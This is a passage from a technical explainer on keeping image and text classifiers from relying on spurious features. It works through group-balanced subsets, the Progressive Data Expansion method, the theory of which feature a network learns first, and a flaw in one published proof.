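# Training first on a group-balanced subset to keep a neural network from learning a spurious feature

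## Groups, spurious features and the balanced subset

A spurious feature is a part of the input that often agrees with the correct answer in the training data but does not determine it. Training strengthens a neural network's reliance on whatever predicts the answer, even if it is irrelevant to the task. The network can therefore score well by using a spurious feature, then fail on inputs where that feature no longer agrees with the answer. Delzer and Bender (2026) recall several cases from the literature in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*. One image classifier identified horses by a copyright tag in the corner of the photograph. A pneumonia detector for chest X-rays relied on hospital-specific markers rather than the lungs.

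One remedy is to train the network first on a small subset of the data in which the spurious feature carries no information about the answer, and to add the rest later. Deng, Yang and colleagues (2023) proposed a procedure of this kind, Progressive Data Expansion (PDE), in *Robust Learning with Progressive Data Expansion Against Spurious Correlation*.

### The four groups of Waterbirds

The usual test case is Waterbirds, a set of composite pictures introduced in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019). Each picture shows a bird cut out of one collection of photographs and pasted onto scenery from another. The task is to tell waterbirds, such as gulls, pelicans and mallards, from landbirds. The background is an ocean or a lake for 95% of the waterbirds and a forest for 95% of the landbirds, and the scenery is swapped for the remaining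 5% of each. The bird is the core feature, the part of the input that determines the label in every picture, and the background is the spurious feature.

Two signs describe each picture. The label $y$ is $+1$ for a waterbird and $-1$ for a landbird; the spurious attribute $a$ is $+1$ for a water background and $-1$ for land. A group consists of all examples that share one combination of $y$ and $a$, so Waterbirds has four groups. LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024), in *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, give their sizes in the training set: 3,498 landbirds on land, 184 landbirds on water, 1,057 waterbirds on water and 56 waterbirds on land, which makes 4,795 pictures. (Some of the labels are wrong, as they also point out, but researchers normally use the uncorrected version.)

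An example is aligned when its spurious attribute agrees with its label, $a = y$, and conflicting when $a = -y$. The 4,555 pictures of landbirds on land and waterbirds on water are aligned, and the other 240 are conflicting. The aligned share $\alpha$ is the fraction of training examples that are aligned, here 4,555 out of 4,795, or 95%. If all four groups had the same size, $\alpha$ would be 1/2.

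### What ordinary training minimises

The network maps a picture $x$ to a number $f(x; W)$, where $W$ is the network's weights. A positive number means "waterbird", a negative one means "landbird", and a number far from zero means a confident answer. The product $y f(x; W)$ is positive exactly when the answer is right. The logistic loss is $\log(1 + e^{-y f(x; W)})$, which is about 0.69 when the product is 0, 0.05 when it is 3, and 3.05 when it is $-3$.

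Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) is the standard way of training. It looks for the weights that make the average penalty over all $N$ training examples as small as possible:

$$L(W) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log\left(1 + e^{-y_i f(x_i; W)}\right).$$

Gradient descent does the minimising in small steps. The gradient $\nabla L$ is the direction in which the average loss rises fastest as the weights change, so each step moves the weights a little way in the opposite direction:

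$$W^{(t+1)} = W^{(t)} - \eta\, \nabla L(W^{(t)}),$$

where the learning rate $\eta$ sets the length of the step. In practice, software usually estimates the gradient from a small random batch of examples at a time.

Differentiating the loss shows how much each picture contributes to a step:

$$-\nabla L(W) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell_i\, y_i\, \nabla f(x_i; W), \qquad \ell_i = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\,y_i f(x_i; W)}}.$$

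The factor $\ell_i$ is the loss weight of example $i$ and lies between 0 and 1. When the initial network weights are small, the outputs start near zero, so every example starts with a loss weight near 1/2. The loss weight falls towards 0 as the network becomes confident in the correct label and rises towards 1 as it becomes confident in the wrong one. The first steps on Waterbirds therefore weight all 4,795 pictures almost equally, and in 4,555 of them the background points to the correct label.

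The ERM objective does not refer to groups, so a model can have high average accuracy and still do very badly on one group. The extreme case is a rule that outputs $a$ and ignores everything else. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) calls this rule the fully spurious predictor. It is right on every aligned example and wrong on every conflicting one. On the Waterbirds training set, it would reach 95% accuracy without using the bird.

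Researchers therefore report worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the group where the model does worst:

$$\min_{y,\,a}\; P\big(\text{sign of } f(x; W) \text{ equals } y \,\big|\, \text{group } (y, a)\big).$$

A predictor that relies entirely on the spurious feature has a worst-group accuracy of zero. Networks trained by ERM score above zero but well below their average accuracy. Sagawa and colleagues measured 97.3% accuracy on average and 60.0% on the worst group for a network that had classified every training image correctly, so its training accuracy did not reveal the gap. More recently, a classifier in *Fisher-Glass Learning* (2026) correctly classified 97.3% of landbirds on land but only 56.5% of waterbirds on land.

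Measuring accuracy on the worst group requires enough test pictures from it. Sagawa and colleagues split the backgrounds evenly within each kind of bird in the test set, which gives 642 pictures of waterbirds on land. They weight the groups by their shares of the training set when reporting average accuracy. Without that weighting, a predictor that used only the background would score 50%.

### Cutting every group to the size of the smallest

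A group-balanced subset of the training data contains every example from the smallest group and the same number drawn at random from each of the other groups. The smallest of the four groups in Waterbirds, waterbirds on land, has 56 pictures, so the subset has 4 × 56 = 224 pictures, or 4.7% of the data. It includes all the waterbirds on land but only 56 of the 3,498 landbirds on land. The remaining 4,571 pictures contain no waterbirds on land.

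This step is older than PDE. *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (2020) formally defines it under the name subsampling. In *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (2021), Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues tested it as a complete training method, discarding the leftover data. In PDE, Deng and colleagues use the subset only to start training.

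Balanced subsets were also built for two larger datasets. One is CelebA, which contains photographs of celebrities' faces. The label is whether the person has blond hair, and the spurious attribute is gender. The smallest of the four groups, blond men, has 1,387 pictures, so the subset takes 1,387 from each group, for a total of 5,548 out of 162,770 (3.4%).

In CelebA, the aligned share is also a poor measure of imbalance because the classes differ in size. If blond women and non-blond men are the aligned groups, the aligned share is 55% by the counts that LaBonte and colleagues list, but only 6% of the blond people are men. The share stays near half because the non-blond class is nearly six times larger and splits about evenly between men and women. Cutting all four groups to the same size removes the imbalance among blond people too.

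CivilComments, the third dataset, needs a looser balancing method. The task is to decide whether an online comment is toxic. According to the documentation of WILDS, the benchmark collection that includes this version of the dataset, classifiers learn to associate toxicity with the mere mention of certain demographic groups. The annotations cover eight identities (male, female, LGBTQ, Christian, Muslim, other religions, Black and White), and one comment may mention several. Eight yes-or-no attributes and a yes-or-no label give $2^9 = 512$ possible groups. Many of these are empty or contain only a few comments, so cutting every group to the size of the smallest would leave nothing.

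Deng and colleagues instead take at most 150 comments from each group, which yields 13,705 of the 269,038 comments, or 5.1%. At most 91 of the 512 groups can therefore have the full 150, so the CivilComments subset is balanced only among its better-filled groups. The size of a balanced subset also depends on how finely the groups are drawn. A coarser division, which distinguishes only whether a comment mentions any identity, has four groups. The smallest has 12,731 comments, so exact balance would give a subset of 50,924, nearly four times as large.

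### Equal classes are not equal groups

Group balance is easy to confuse with class balance, which requires only that each label occur equally often. Class balance is easier to achieve because it needs no information about backgrounds. Waterbirds has 3,682 landbirds and 1,113 waterbirds, so one could balance the classes by dropping landbirds at random until 1,113 remain. This would roughly preserve the proportion of landbirds on each background, leaving about 1,057 on land and 56 on water. The table compares this result, calculated from the published counts, with the group-balanced subset.

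| | Full training set | Class-balanced subset | Group-balanced subset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | about 1,057 | 56 |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | about 56 | 56 |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 56 | 56 |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 1,057 | 56 |
| All landbirds / all waterbirds | 3,682 / 1,113 | 1,113 / 1,113 | 112 / 112 |
| Aligned share α | 95% | 95% | 50% |

In the class-balanced subset the two kinds of bird are equally common, but the background still gives the right label 95 times in 100, so dropping more than half the data has not weakened the spurious correlation. It has also cut the landbirds on water from 184 to about 56. LaBonte and colleagues found that class-balanced subsetting lowered worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, and they attributed this to the loss of images from this small group within the larger class. On CelebA the same operation helped, because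 the only small group there, blond men, belongs to the smaller class and so loses no images.

Group balance always brings class balance with it, as the last column shows. The reverse does not hold.

### The two-stage procedure

PDE has a warm-up stage and an expansion stage. During the warm-up, the network trains only on the group-balanced subset, for a fixed number of epochs (passes over the subset). Deng and colleagues used 140 epochs for Waterbirds, so the network saw 31,360 pictures, counting repeats, about as many as in six and a half passes over the full training set. During the expansion, the remaining examples join the subset in small random portions while training continues. For Waterbirds, they added ten pictures every ten epochs. PDE returns the version of the network that had the highest worst-group accuracy on a separate validation set.

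The procedure requires group labels. Somebody has to record the background as well as the bird for each training picture, and also for each validation picture, because choosing the final network depends on those labels. The network never receives $a$ as an input, so a new picture needs no such label. The procedure cannot balance an attribute that nobody recorded. Deng and colleagues take the labels as given and leave finding unknown groups to other work. But Delzer and Bender observe that such annotations are rarely available in practice, and LaBonte and colleagues mention cost, privacy and fairness as obstacles to collecting them.

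The case for starting on so little data depends on the claim that when exactly half the examples are aligned, the aligned examples push the network towards the spurious feature as strongly as the conflicting examples push it away at the start of training, so the network first learns the bird rather than the background.

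## When the spurious feature is learned first: feature strength and group proportions

Whether a network trained on unbalanced data learns the background before the bird depends on how large each feature is in the input and how often the background agrees with the label. Deng and colleagues worked out how for artificial inputs that contain one core feature, one spurious feature and some noise. These inputs are far simpler than photographs, but one can follow every training step by hand.

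### Inputs with two features

Each input consists of three vectors of $d$ entries each. Deng and colleagues call them patches, after the small regions of an image that a convolutional network processes one at a time.

- The core patch is $\beta_c\, y\, v_c$.
- The spurious patch is $\beta_s\, a\, v_s$.
- The noise patch is a random vector $\xi$ with independent Gaussian entries of variance $\sigma_p^2/d$, so its length is about $\sigma_p$.

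The directions $v_c$ and $v_s$ are orthogonal unit vectors, and the positive feature strengths $\beta_c$ and $\beta_s$ set the magnitudes of the two patches. The label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ at random, and the spurious attribute $a$ equals $y$ with probability $\alpha > 1/2$. In terms of Waterbirds, the landbird vector is the negative of the waterbird vector, and the same holds for land and water backgrounds. The patches come in any order, just as a bird may appear anywhere in a picture.

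If a network always learned the most reliable feature first, it would start with the core feature.

The network has $J$ neurons, each with a weight vector $w_j$. A neuron takes the inner product of its weights with each patch and cubes the result, and the output is the sum over all neurons and patches:

$$f(x; W) = \sum_{j=1}^{J}\sum_{p=1}^{3} \langle w_j, x^{(p)}\rangle^3.$$

The order of the patches does not matter because the network adds up their contributions. Cubing a number preserves its sign, so reversing the sign of a patch reverses the sign of its contribution to the output.

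Two numbers per neuron are enough to track what the network has learned: the core alignment $c_j = \langle w_j, v_c\rangle$ and the spurious alignment $s_j = \langle w_j, v_s\rangle$. The core patch adds $(\beta_c\, y\, c_j)^3 = y\,\beta_c^3 c_j^3$ to the output, and the spurious patch adds $a\,\beta_s^3 s_j^3$. Summing over the neurons gives the core margin and the spurious margin,

$$\gamma_c = \beta_c^3 \sum_j c_j^3, \qquad \gamma_s = \beta_s^3 \sum_j s_j^3.$$

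Apart from noise, $y f(x; W)$ equals $\gamma_c + \gamma_s$ on an aligned example and $\gamma_c - \gamma_s$ on a conflicting one. The network therefore misclassifies the conflicting examples once the spurious margin $\gamma_s$ exceeds the core margin $\gamma_c$.

### How one training step changes a neuron

In a step of gradient descent, example $i$ contributes $\ell_i\, y_i \nabla f(x_i; W)$, where $\ell_i$ is its loss weight. Differentiating the cube with respect to $w_j$ gives three times the squared inner product, times the patch itself. For the core patch, the contribution before multiplying by $\ell_i$ is

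$$y_i \cdot 3(\beta_c\, y_i\, c_j)^2 \cdot \beta_c\, y_i\, v_c = 3\beta_c^3\, c_j^2\, v_c,$$

and for the spurious patch it is

$$y_i \cdot 3(\beta_s\, a_i\, s_j)^2 \cdot \beta_s\, a_i\, v_s = 3\beta_s^3\, (y_i a_i)\, s_j^2\, v_s.$$

The label drops out of the first expression because $y_i^2 = 1$, so every example increases the core alignment, whatever its group. The second expression keeps the product $y_i a_i$, which is $+1$ for aligned examples and $-1$ for conflicting ones, so they move the spurious alignment in opposite directions.

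Averaging over the $N$ examples and multiplying by the learning rate $\eta$ gives the updates

$$c_j^{(t+1)} = c_j^{(t)} + \frac{3\eta\beta_c^3}{N}\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell_i\Big)\big(c_j^{(t)}\big)^2,$$

$$s_j^{(t+1)} = s_j^{(t)} + \frac{3\eta\beta_s^3}{N}\Big(\sum_{\text{aligned}}\ell_i - \sum_{\text{conflicting}}\ell_i\Big)\big(s_j^{(t)}\big)^2.$$

Deng and colleagues leave the noise patch out of both formulas. A noise vector overlaps with $v_c$ or $v_s$ positively as often as negatively, so the effect of noise on the two alignments roughly averages out over many examples. Noise could still matter if the neurons began to memorise the noise patches of individual examples. The proof rules this out by adopting an assumption from earlier work that the neurons' alignment with the noise in aligned examples stays small throughout training.

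At the start, every loss weight is close to 1/2. The sum of the loss weights is then about $N/2$, and the aligned sum minus the conflicting sum is about $(2\alpha - 1)N/2$. Both updates take the form $x + \eta A x^2$, with the early coefficients

$$A_c = \tfrac{3}{2}\beta_c^3, \qquad A_s = \tfrac{3}{2}\beta_s^3(2\alpha - 1).$$

The factor $2\alpha - 1$ is the share of aligned examples minus the share of conflicting ones. When the classes are equally large, it is also the difference between a background's frequencies in the two classes. For example, a water background appears behind 95% of the waterbirds and 5% of the landbirds, so the factor is 0.9. *Data Augmentation as Feature Manipulation* (2022) sketches an earlier argument of this kind without fully proving it. In that argument, the time a network needs to fit examples through a spurious feature is inversely proportional to the difference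 between the feature's frequencies in the two classes.

### Why a small lead becomes decisive

Each alignment grows in proportion to its own square, so growth speeds up as the alignment gets larger. For small steps, the rule $x_{t+1} = x_t + \eta A x_t^2$ is close to the differential equation $dx/dt = \eta A x^2$, whose solution is

$$x_t = \frac{x_0}{1 - \eta A x_0 t}.$$

The denominator reaches zero at $t = 1/(\eta A x_0)$, the takeoff time. Halfway to takeoff, the alignment has only doubled. After 90% of that time it is ten times its starting value, and after 99% it is a hundred times. The formula breaks down close to takeoff because the loss weights fall once the output is no longer small, but by then the network has learned the feature.

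Deng and colleagues used $\beta_c = 0.2$, $\beta_s = 1$ and $\alpha = 0.98$ in their synthetic data. The early coefficients are then

$$A_c = 1.5 \times 0.2^3 = 0.012, \qquad A_s = 1.5 \times 0.96 = 1.44.$$

Suppose a core alignment and a spurious alignment both start at $x_0$. The spurious one rises sharply at $t = 1/(1.44\,\eta x_0)$. At that time, the core alignment is $x_0/(1 - 0.012/1.44)$, or $1.008\,x_0$. It has therefore grown by less than 1% when the network has learned the spurious feature.

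A 120-fold difference between the coefficients would matter under almost any growth rule, but the square makes much smaller differences matter too. If the core coefficient were 90% of the spurious one, the core alignment would grow about tenfold while the spurious alignment grew a thousandfold. If each alignment instead grew in proportion to itself, the core alignment would grow about 500-fold while the spurious alignment grew a thousandfold.

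### The theorem and the two published conditions

Theorem 2.2 of Deng and colleagues turns this reasoning into bounds. The initial weights are random with mean 0 and a small standard deviation $\sigma_0$. During the first $T_0$ steps, every neuron satisfies

$$\tilde\Theta(\eta)\,\beta_s^3(2\alpha-1)\,s_j^2 \;\le\; \Delta s_j \;\le\; \tilde\Theta(\eta)\,\beta_s^3\,\alpha\, s_j^2,$$

$$\tilde\Theta(\eta)\,\beta_c^3\,\alpha\, c_j^2 \;\le\; \Delta c_j \;\le\; \tilde\Theta(\eta)\,\beta_c^3\, c_j^2,$$

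where $\Delta$ denotes the change in one step and $\tilde\Theta(\eta)$ stands for $\eta$ multiplied by constants and logarithmic factors. The bounds differ because they treat the conflicting examples in opposite ways. The upper bound on the spurious update ignores them altogether, which leaves the factor $\alpha$. The lower bound counts them in full, which leaves $\alpha - (1-\alpha) = 2\alpha - 1$.

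The spurious feature takes off after $T_0$ steps, where $T_0$ is of order $1/(\eta\beta_s^3\sigma_0)$. By then, with high probability, the largest spurious alignment has reached order $1/\beta_s$, large enough for a single neuron to contribute about 1 to the spurious margin. The largest core alignment is still of order $\sigma_0$, as it was at initialization. The spurious term therefore dominates the output, and the network acts as the fully spurious predictor, which outputs $a$.

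From the bounds, Deng and colleagues read off two conditions:

- The network learns the spurious feature first if $\beta_c^3 < \beta_s^3(2\alpha - 1)$.
- The network learns the core feature first if $\beta_c > \beta_s$.

The first condition can hold only if the groups are unbalanced and the spurious feature is the stronger one. Dividing by $\beta_s^3$ and taking the cube root gives a threshold for the ratio of the strengths, $\beta_c/\beta_s < (2\alpha-1)^{1/3}$. The table gives values calculated from this formula.

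| Aligned share α | 2α − 1 | Spurious feature first if β_c/β_s is below |
|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| 0.95 (as in Waterbirds) | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.79 |
| 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.58 |

Because the strengths enter as cubes, the threshold falls slowly as the groups become more even. At the aligned share of Waterbirds, a background only 4% stronger than the bird meets the condition. A spurious feature twice as strong as the core feature has eight times its cube, so it meets the condition at any aligned share above 56%. Making the groups somewhat more even therefore does little against a strong spurious feature. (At exactly one half the factor $2\alpha - 1$ vanishes, and no ratio of strengths meets the condition.)

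The theorem covers only the first $T_0$ steps, so it shows which feature the network learns first but not what it learns later. The update rules give a rough estimate of how much later it learns the core feature. The spurious alignment stops growing when the conflicting examples, now with loss weights near 1, offset the many aligned examples, whose loss weights are near 0. If the core margin is still negligible at that point, the average loss weight is $2\alpha(1-\alpha)$, compared with 1/2 at the start. The core coefficient is then $4\alpha(1-\alpha)$ times its initial value, or about 0.08 times for $\alpha = 0.98$; *Complexity Matters* (2024) derives the same factor for a different learning task. With the feature strengths in the synthetic data, the core feature would start growing rapidly only after about 1,500 times as many steps as the spurious feature. However, networks do not always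 learn one feature and then the other, and LaBonte and Muthukumar analysed a model in which the learning of the two overlaps.

### Between the two conditions

The published conditions do not cover every case. With $\alpha = 0.75$, $\beta_s = 1$ and $\beta_c = 0.9$, the core feature is weaker than the spurious one, so the second condition fails. The first also fails, because $0.9^3$ is 0.73, above $2\alpha - 1 = 0.5$. The uncovered range of $\beta_c/\beta_s$ is narrow at $\alpha = 0.98$, from 0.99 to 1, but at $\alpha = 0.6$ it extends from 0.58 to 1.

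This gap comes from the bounds. Deng and colleagues show that the core feature is learned first by comparing a lower bound on its growth, $\beta_c^3\alpha$, with an upper bound on the spurious feature's growth, $\beta_s^3\alpha$. The upper bound leaves out the conflicting examples, which slow the spurious feature from the first step. The exact early coefficients in the example are 1.09 for the core feature and 0.75 for the spurious one. From equal starting points, the core feature takes off first, and the spurious alignment has only about tripled by then.

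Later changes in the loss weights do not reverse the order in this range. Once the spurious margin is positive, conflicting examples have larger loss weights than aligned ones, which reduces the spurious coefficient relative to the core coefficient. So when the starting alignments are equal, the two published conditions become a single boundary at $\beta_c^3 = \beta_s^3(2\alpha-1)$. This single boundary follows from the update rules but is not part of the theorem.

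Starting alignments differ in practice because the initial weights are random. About half of a feature's alignments start out negative. These rise towards zero and stall near it, because the growth term is proportional to the square of the alignment. The largest positive alignment is the first to grow rapidly, and Deng and colleagues base their estimate of $T_0$ on that neuron. The network therefore first learns the feature for which the product of the coefficient and the largest starting alignment is greater.

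Deng and colleagues' argument draws on a general lemma proved in *Towards Understanding Ensemble, Knowledge Distillation and Self-Distillation in Deep Learning* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2020). The lemma compares two sequences that each grow at a rate proportional to their current value raised to the power $q-1$, where the second sequence's coefficient is $S$ times the first's. The first sequence reaches a constant size while the second is still small, provided it starts ahead by slightly more than a factor of $S^{1/(q-2)}$. For the cubic activation, $q$ is 3, so the required factor is $S$. A feature with half the coefficient of another can therefore still be learned first if its best neuron starts more than twice as far along as the other feature's best neuron.

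The starting weights affect which feature is learned first mainly when the core and spurious coefficients are close. A numerical estimate shows this for 40 neurons, as in the synthetic experiments, assuming independent normal starting alignments and fixed coefficients. If the core coefficient is 90% of the spurious one, the network learns the core feature first in about 37% of random initialisations, even though the published condition predicts that it learns the spurious feature first. If the core coefficient is half the spurious one, this happens in only 1% to 2% of initialisations. At $\alpha = 0.98$, these two cases correspond to strength ratios $\beta_c/\beta_s$ of 0.95 and 0.78. When the coefficients differ 120-fold, the starting weights barely affect the order.

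The proof avoids the problem by assuming that the gap between the two coefficients widens as the dimension $d$ grows. In the version of the lemma that Deng and colleagues apply, the larger coefficient stays constant while the smaller one tends to zero. They therefore assume that $\beta_c^3$ tends to zero while $\beta_s^3(2\alpha-1)$ does not, and their definition of the data already requires $\beta_c$ to be much smaller than $\beta_s$. They then state the condition as a plain inequality, which a 1% difference would satisfy. The theorem establishes this condition only for a large gap, and when the gap is small the inequality indicates only which feature has the advantage. The theorem's data model excludes the case $\beta_c > \beta_s$, so conclusions about that case rely on the same growth argument with the roles exchanged.

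### The synthetic experiments

Deng and colleagues tested the theory on data generated from their own model. They drew 10,000 training and 10,000 test examples in 50 dimensions, shuffled the three patches of each, and trained a network of 40 neurons with cubic activation. With $\alpha = 0.98$, only about 200 training examples were conflicting. The core patch had length 0.2 and the spurious patch had length 1. The noise patch, with $\sigma_p = 0.78$, was nearly four times as long as the core patch but shorter than the spurious patch.

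They trained the network to convergence by ERM, using plain gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.1. Worst-group test accuracy was 0% and overall test accuracy was 97.71%, almost exactly the values of the fully spurious predictor. The largest spurious alignment rose quickly as the training loss fell, while the largest core alignment barely moved, which is also consistent with the network relying on the spurious feature.

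Adding momentum, which carries part of each earlier step into the next, did not change either accuracy. The network still learned the spurious feature, but in fewer steps.

A second experiment swapped the strengths, setting $\beta_c$ to 1 and $\beta_s$ to 0.2, but kept the aligned share at 0.98, so the spurious feature still agreed with the label in 98% of the examples. This time the core alignment grew and the network learned the core feature. A large majority of aligned examples is therefore not enough to make a network learn the spurious feature first.

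Both experiments are far from the boundary between the two outcomes. The early coefficients favour the spurious feature by a factor of 120 in the first and the core feature by a factor of 130 in the second. The results confirm which feature is learned first in two clear cases, but they do not test the cube in the condition or how slowly the threshold falls as the groups become more even. Testing these would require feature strengths much closer together and several values of $\alpha$.

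### Strength in other models

The cube in the condition comes from the cubic activation, and other networks give other exponents. *Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias* (Yang, Dziugaite and colleagues, 2024) studies a two-layer network with more common activation functions, trained to minimize the squared difference between output and label. Each input is a single vector, the sum of a core feature, a spurious feature and noise. At the beginning of training the network behaves almost like a linear model, and each feature's contribution to the output grows at a steady rate. For the core feature, this rate is proportional to its squared length times the size of the class. For the spurious feature, it is proportional to its squared length times the difference between the two classes in the number of examples that carry it.

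With two equally large classes, and in the notation used here, the spurious contribution grows faster if

$$\beta_s^2(2\alpha - 1) > \beta_c^2.$$

The threshold for $\beta_c/\beta_s$ is then the square root of $2\alpha - 1$ instead of the cube root. It is 0.95 at $\alpha = 0.95$, 0.71 at 0.75 and 0.45 at 0.6, so making the groups more balanced helps somewhat more than in the cubic network. Because growth is at a steady rate, a small lead stays small. Near the boundary, both features contribute to the output from the start.

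The formula of Yang and colleagues also accounts for classes of different sizes, which the single number $\alpha$ does not reflect. In Waterbirds, 1,057 waterbirds and 184 landbirds have a water background, a difference of 873, compared with 1,113 waterbirds in all. For land backgrounds the difference is 3,442, compared with 3,682 landbirds. By this calculation, the network learns a water background faster than it learns the waterbird if the background's squared strength is at least 27% greater. For a land background and a landbird, the squared strength needs to be only 7% greater.

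*Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (Fazla and Hashemi, 2026) derives a third version of the condition for very wide networks. In these networks, a fixed function of two inputs, the neural tangent kernel, describes how a training step on one input changes the output on the other. The paper assumes that separate weights process the two features, and that the kernel is the sum of a core part of size $k_c$ and a spurious part of size $k_s$. Under these assumptions, at the start of training, the core margin grows at the rate $k_c/2$ and the spurious margin at the rate $k_s(2\alpha-1)/2$. If $k_s(2\alpha - 1)$ exceeds $k_c$, the expected loss on aligned examples immediately falls below its initial value of 0.69, and the expected loss on conflicting examples rises above it.

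This condition contains no exponent, partly because it defines feature strength differently. In a linear model, a feature of strength $\beta$ in the input contributes $\beta^2$ to the kernel, so the condition written in terms of input strengths is the same as the one that follows from the work of Yang and colleagues.

Fazla and Hashemi tested their theory by training a linear model on inputs with two entries, $\beta_c y$ and $\beta_s a$, for many combinations of strength ratio and aligned share. They recorded the highest loss on conflicting examples and report that the behaviour changes where $\beta_s(2\alpha-1)$ passes $\beta_c$. For these inputs, however, their theorem puts the boundary at $\beta_s^2(2\alpha-1) = \beta_c^2$. The experiment is therefore good evidence that strength and proportion can compensate for each other, but weaker evidence for the exact boundary.

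They also allow the strengths to vary between examples. The loss on a conflicting example then rises at the start only if that example's spurious feature is strong enough relative to its core feature. Among pictures of waterbirds on land, for example, the loss may fall from the first step on a picture with a conspicuous bird and an indistinct background, while it rises on others.

### Evidence from trained networks

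Nobody has measured $\beta_c$ and $\beta_s$ for a photograph. Deng and colleagues consider Waterbirds an instance of their first condition because backgrounds are much easier to learn than the details of birds, and Fazla and Hashemi treat the two strengths as unknown. But one can observe the order of learning. Fazla and Hashemi trained a ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer image network, on Waterbirds. Every few epochs, they recorded its average output for landbirds on land, using the full pictures, the birds alone and the backgrounds alone. The output for the backgrounds settled much earlier than the output for the birds, which is the order the two-feature model predicts for a strong spurious feature.

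In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) separated the effects of strength and proportion by varying them independently in artificial data. The core feature predicted the label correctly 90% of the time, and the other feature was at most as reliable. They made the other feature easier to extract by multiplying it by a larger factor, which corresponds to raising $\beta_s$. When both features were equally reliable, the networks relied more on the amplified one. With enough amplification, they relied more on it even when it was less reliable.

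The preference depended on the network as well as the data. Linear models showed little of it. A single hidden layer with a nonlinear activation was enough to produce it, and deeper networks showed more. These results concern the decisions of fully trained models, so they do not contradict Fazla and Hashemi's linear experiment, where a strong spurious feature had an advantage early in training.

Hermann and colleagues repeated the test with images of a circle and a square, in which each shape's colour encoded one of the features. A ResNet-18 relied too much on the circle's colour when the circle covered more of the image, even if that colour was the less reliable cue. Backgrounds usually fill more of a photograph than the object in front of them, so size alone could make a background the stronger feature.

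### Noise relative to signal

How easy a feature is to learn depends on both its size and how consistent it is across examples. A large feature that looks different in every example may be harder to learn than a small one that always looks the same. Yang and colleagues measure this with the noise-to-signal ratio $R = \sigma/\lVert v\rVert$, where $\lVert v\rVert$ is the length of the feature and $\sigma$ is the noise along it. A feature with a low ratio is easy to learn. For example, a plain blue sea would have a low ratio, while a bird that appears in many poses and plumages would have a high one.

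The ratio becomes important after the first phase of steady growth, when the network has got as far as a linear model can and is about to learn more complicated functions. For this moment Yang and colleagues prove a bound, assuming that the classes are equally large and that the conflicting examples make up a vanishing share of the data. On an example from a large aligned group, the core feature contributes at most about

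$$\sqrt{2}\,\frac{R_s}{R_c}$$

to the output, where $R_s$ and $R_c$ are the ratios of the spurious and the core feature. If the core feature is ten times as noisy relative to its size, its contribution is at most about 0.14, while the target output is 1 or $-1$. The spurious feature supplies most of the rest.

This measure cannot be converted into the feature strengths that Deng and colleagues use. In their data, every core patch is exactly $v_c$ or $-v_c$ times the same number, and all the noise is in a separate patch. Both features therefore have a noise-to-signal ratio of zero and differ only in size. The two analyses isolate different reasons why a background might be easier to learn than a bird, and a real background may have both advantages.

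Yang and colleagues illustrate their results with Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits in which colour is the spurious feature. They grouped the digits into five classes of two and gave 99.5% of the training images in each class the same colour. During the first two epochs, the output of a small convolutional network depended almost entirely on the colour. After ordinary training, its accuracy was 0% on the worst group and 20.1% on average, which is about chance for five classes.

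## Why equal groups cancel the spurious gradient

In the two-feature model, the early growth coefficient of the spurious feature, $\tfrac32\beta_s^3(2\alpha-1)$, is zero when exactly half the examples are aligned. The coefficient of the core feature, $\tfrac32\beta_c^3$, does not depend on $\alpha$. Training on a group-balanced subset should therefore leave the spurious alignments at their initial values while the core alignments grow, however weak the core feature is. In Lemma 3.1, their theoretical basis for the warm-up, Deng and colleagues state that if $\alpha = 1/2$ in the training data, the gradient along $v_s$ "will be 0 from the beginning of training".

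### The argument and its premises

With $N/2$ aligned and $N/2$ conflicting examples, the update for the spurious alignment of neuron $j$ becomes

$$\Delta s_j = \tfrac{3}{2}\,\eta\,\beta_s^3\,\big(\bar\ell_{\text{aligned}} - \bar\ell_{\text{conflicting}}\big)\, s_j^2,$$

where the bars denote average loss weights. The claim that this update is zero rests on five premises:

1. The subset contains as many aligned as conflicting examples.
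2. The average loss weight is the same in both sets.
3. The core and the spurious feature enter each neuron separately.
4. The initial weights are small and random.
5. Each step of gradient descent uses the whole subset.

The two sides cancel when they have equal numbers of examples and equal average loss weights. Small initial weights keep every output near zero, so the loss weights should be equal at the start. Because the features are separate, the gradient along $v_s$ has no further term that depends on the core patch. Each full-batch step uses the whole subset, so an equality across the subset also holds in every step.

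The premise that the groups are equal in size holds by construction. The Waterbirds subset has 112 aligned and 112 conflicting pictures, provided the recorded backgrounds are right. The premise that the features are separate also holds by construction, but only in the model, where each neuron cubes its response to each patch before adding the results. If a neuron cubed the sum of its responses instead, the gradient would contain a term that balancing the groups does not cancel. The other premises need closer examination, above all the premise that the loss weights are equal.

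### The gap in the published proof

The proof of Lemma 3.1 starts with the exact gradient along $v_s$, which contains the sum of the loss weights of the aligned examples minus the sum for the conflicting ones. Using the fact that every loss weight is $\Theta(1)$ in the early iterations, the proof replaces this difference with a constant times the difference in the number of examples, which is zero because the groups are equal in size.

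The replacement is not valid because $\Theta(1)$ means only that a quantity stays between two positive constants as the dimension grows. Loss weights of 0.4 and 0.6 are both $\Theta(1)$, yet 112 examples at 0.4 do not cancel 112 examples at 0.6. Taking the loss weights out of the sums requires a common value, or at least equal averages, and the proof establishes neither.

The time span the lemma applies to is also unclear. Its proof covers the steps before $T_0$, the point at which the spurious feature starts growing rapidly. But $T_0$ comes from the theorem on unbalanced data, and its full formula in the appendix divides by $2\alpha - 1$, which is zero when the groups are balanced. In the text around the lemma, Deng and colleagues say more cautiously that both sets contribute "nearly the same amount" of gradient with opposite signs. This weaker claim is correct for the first steps, and a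 short calculation shows what happens afterwards.

### A pull back towards zero

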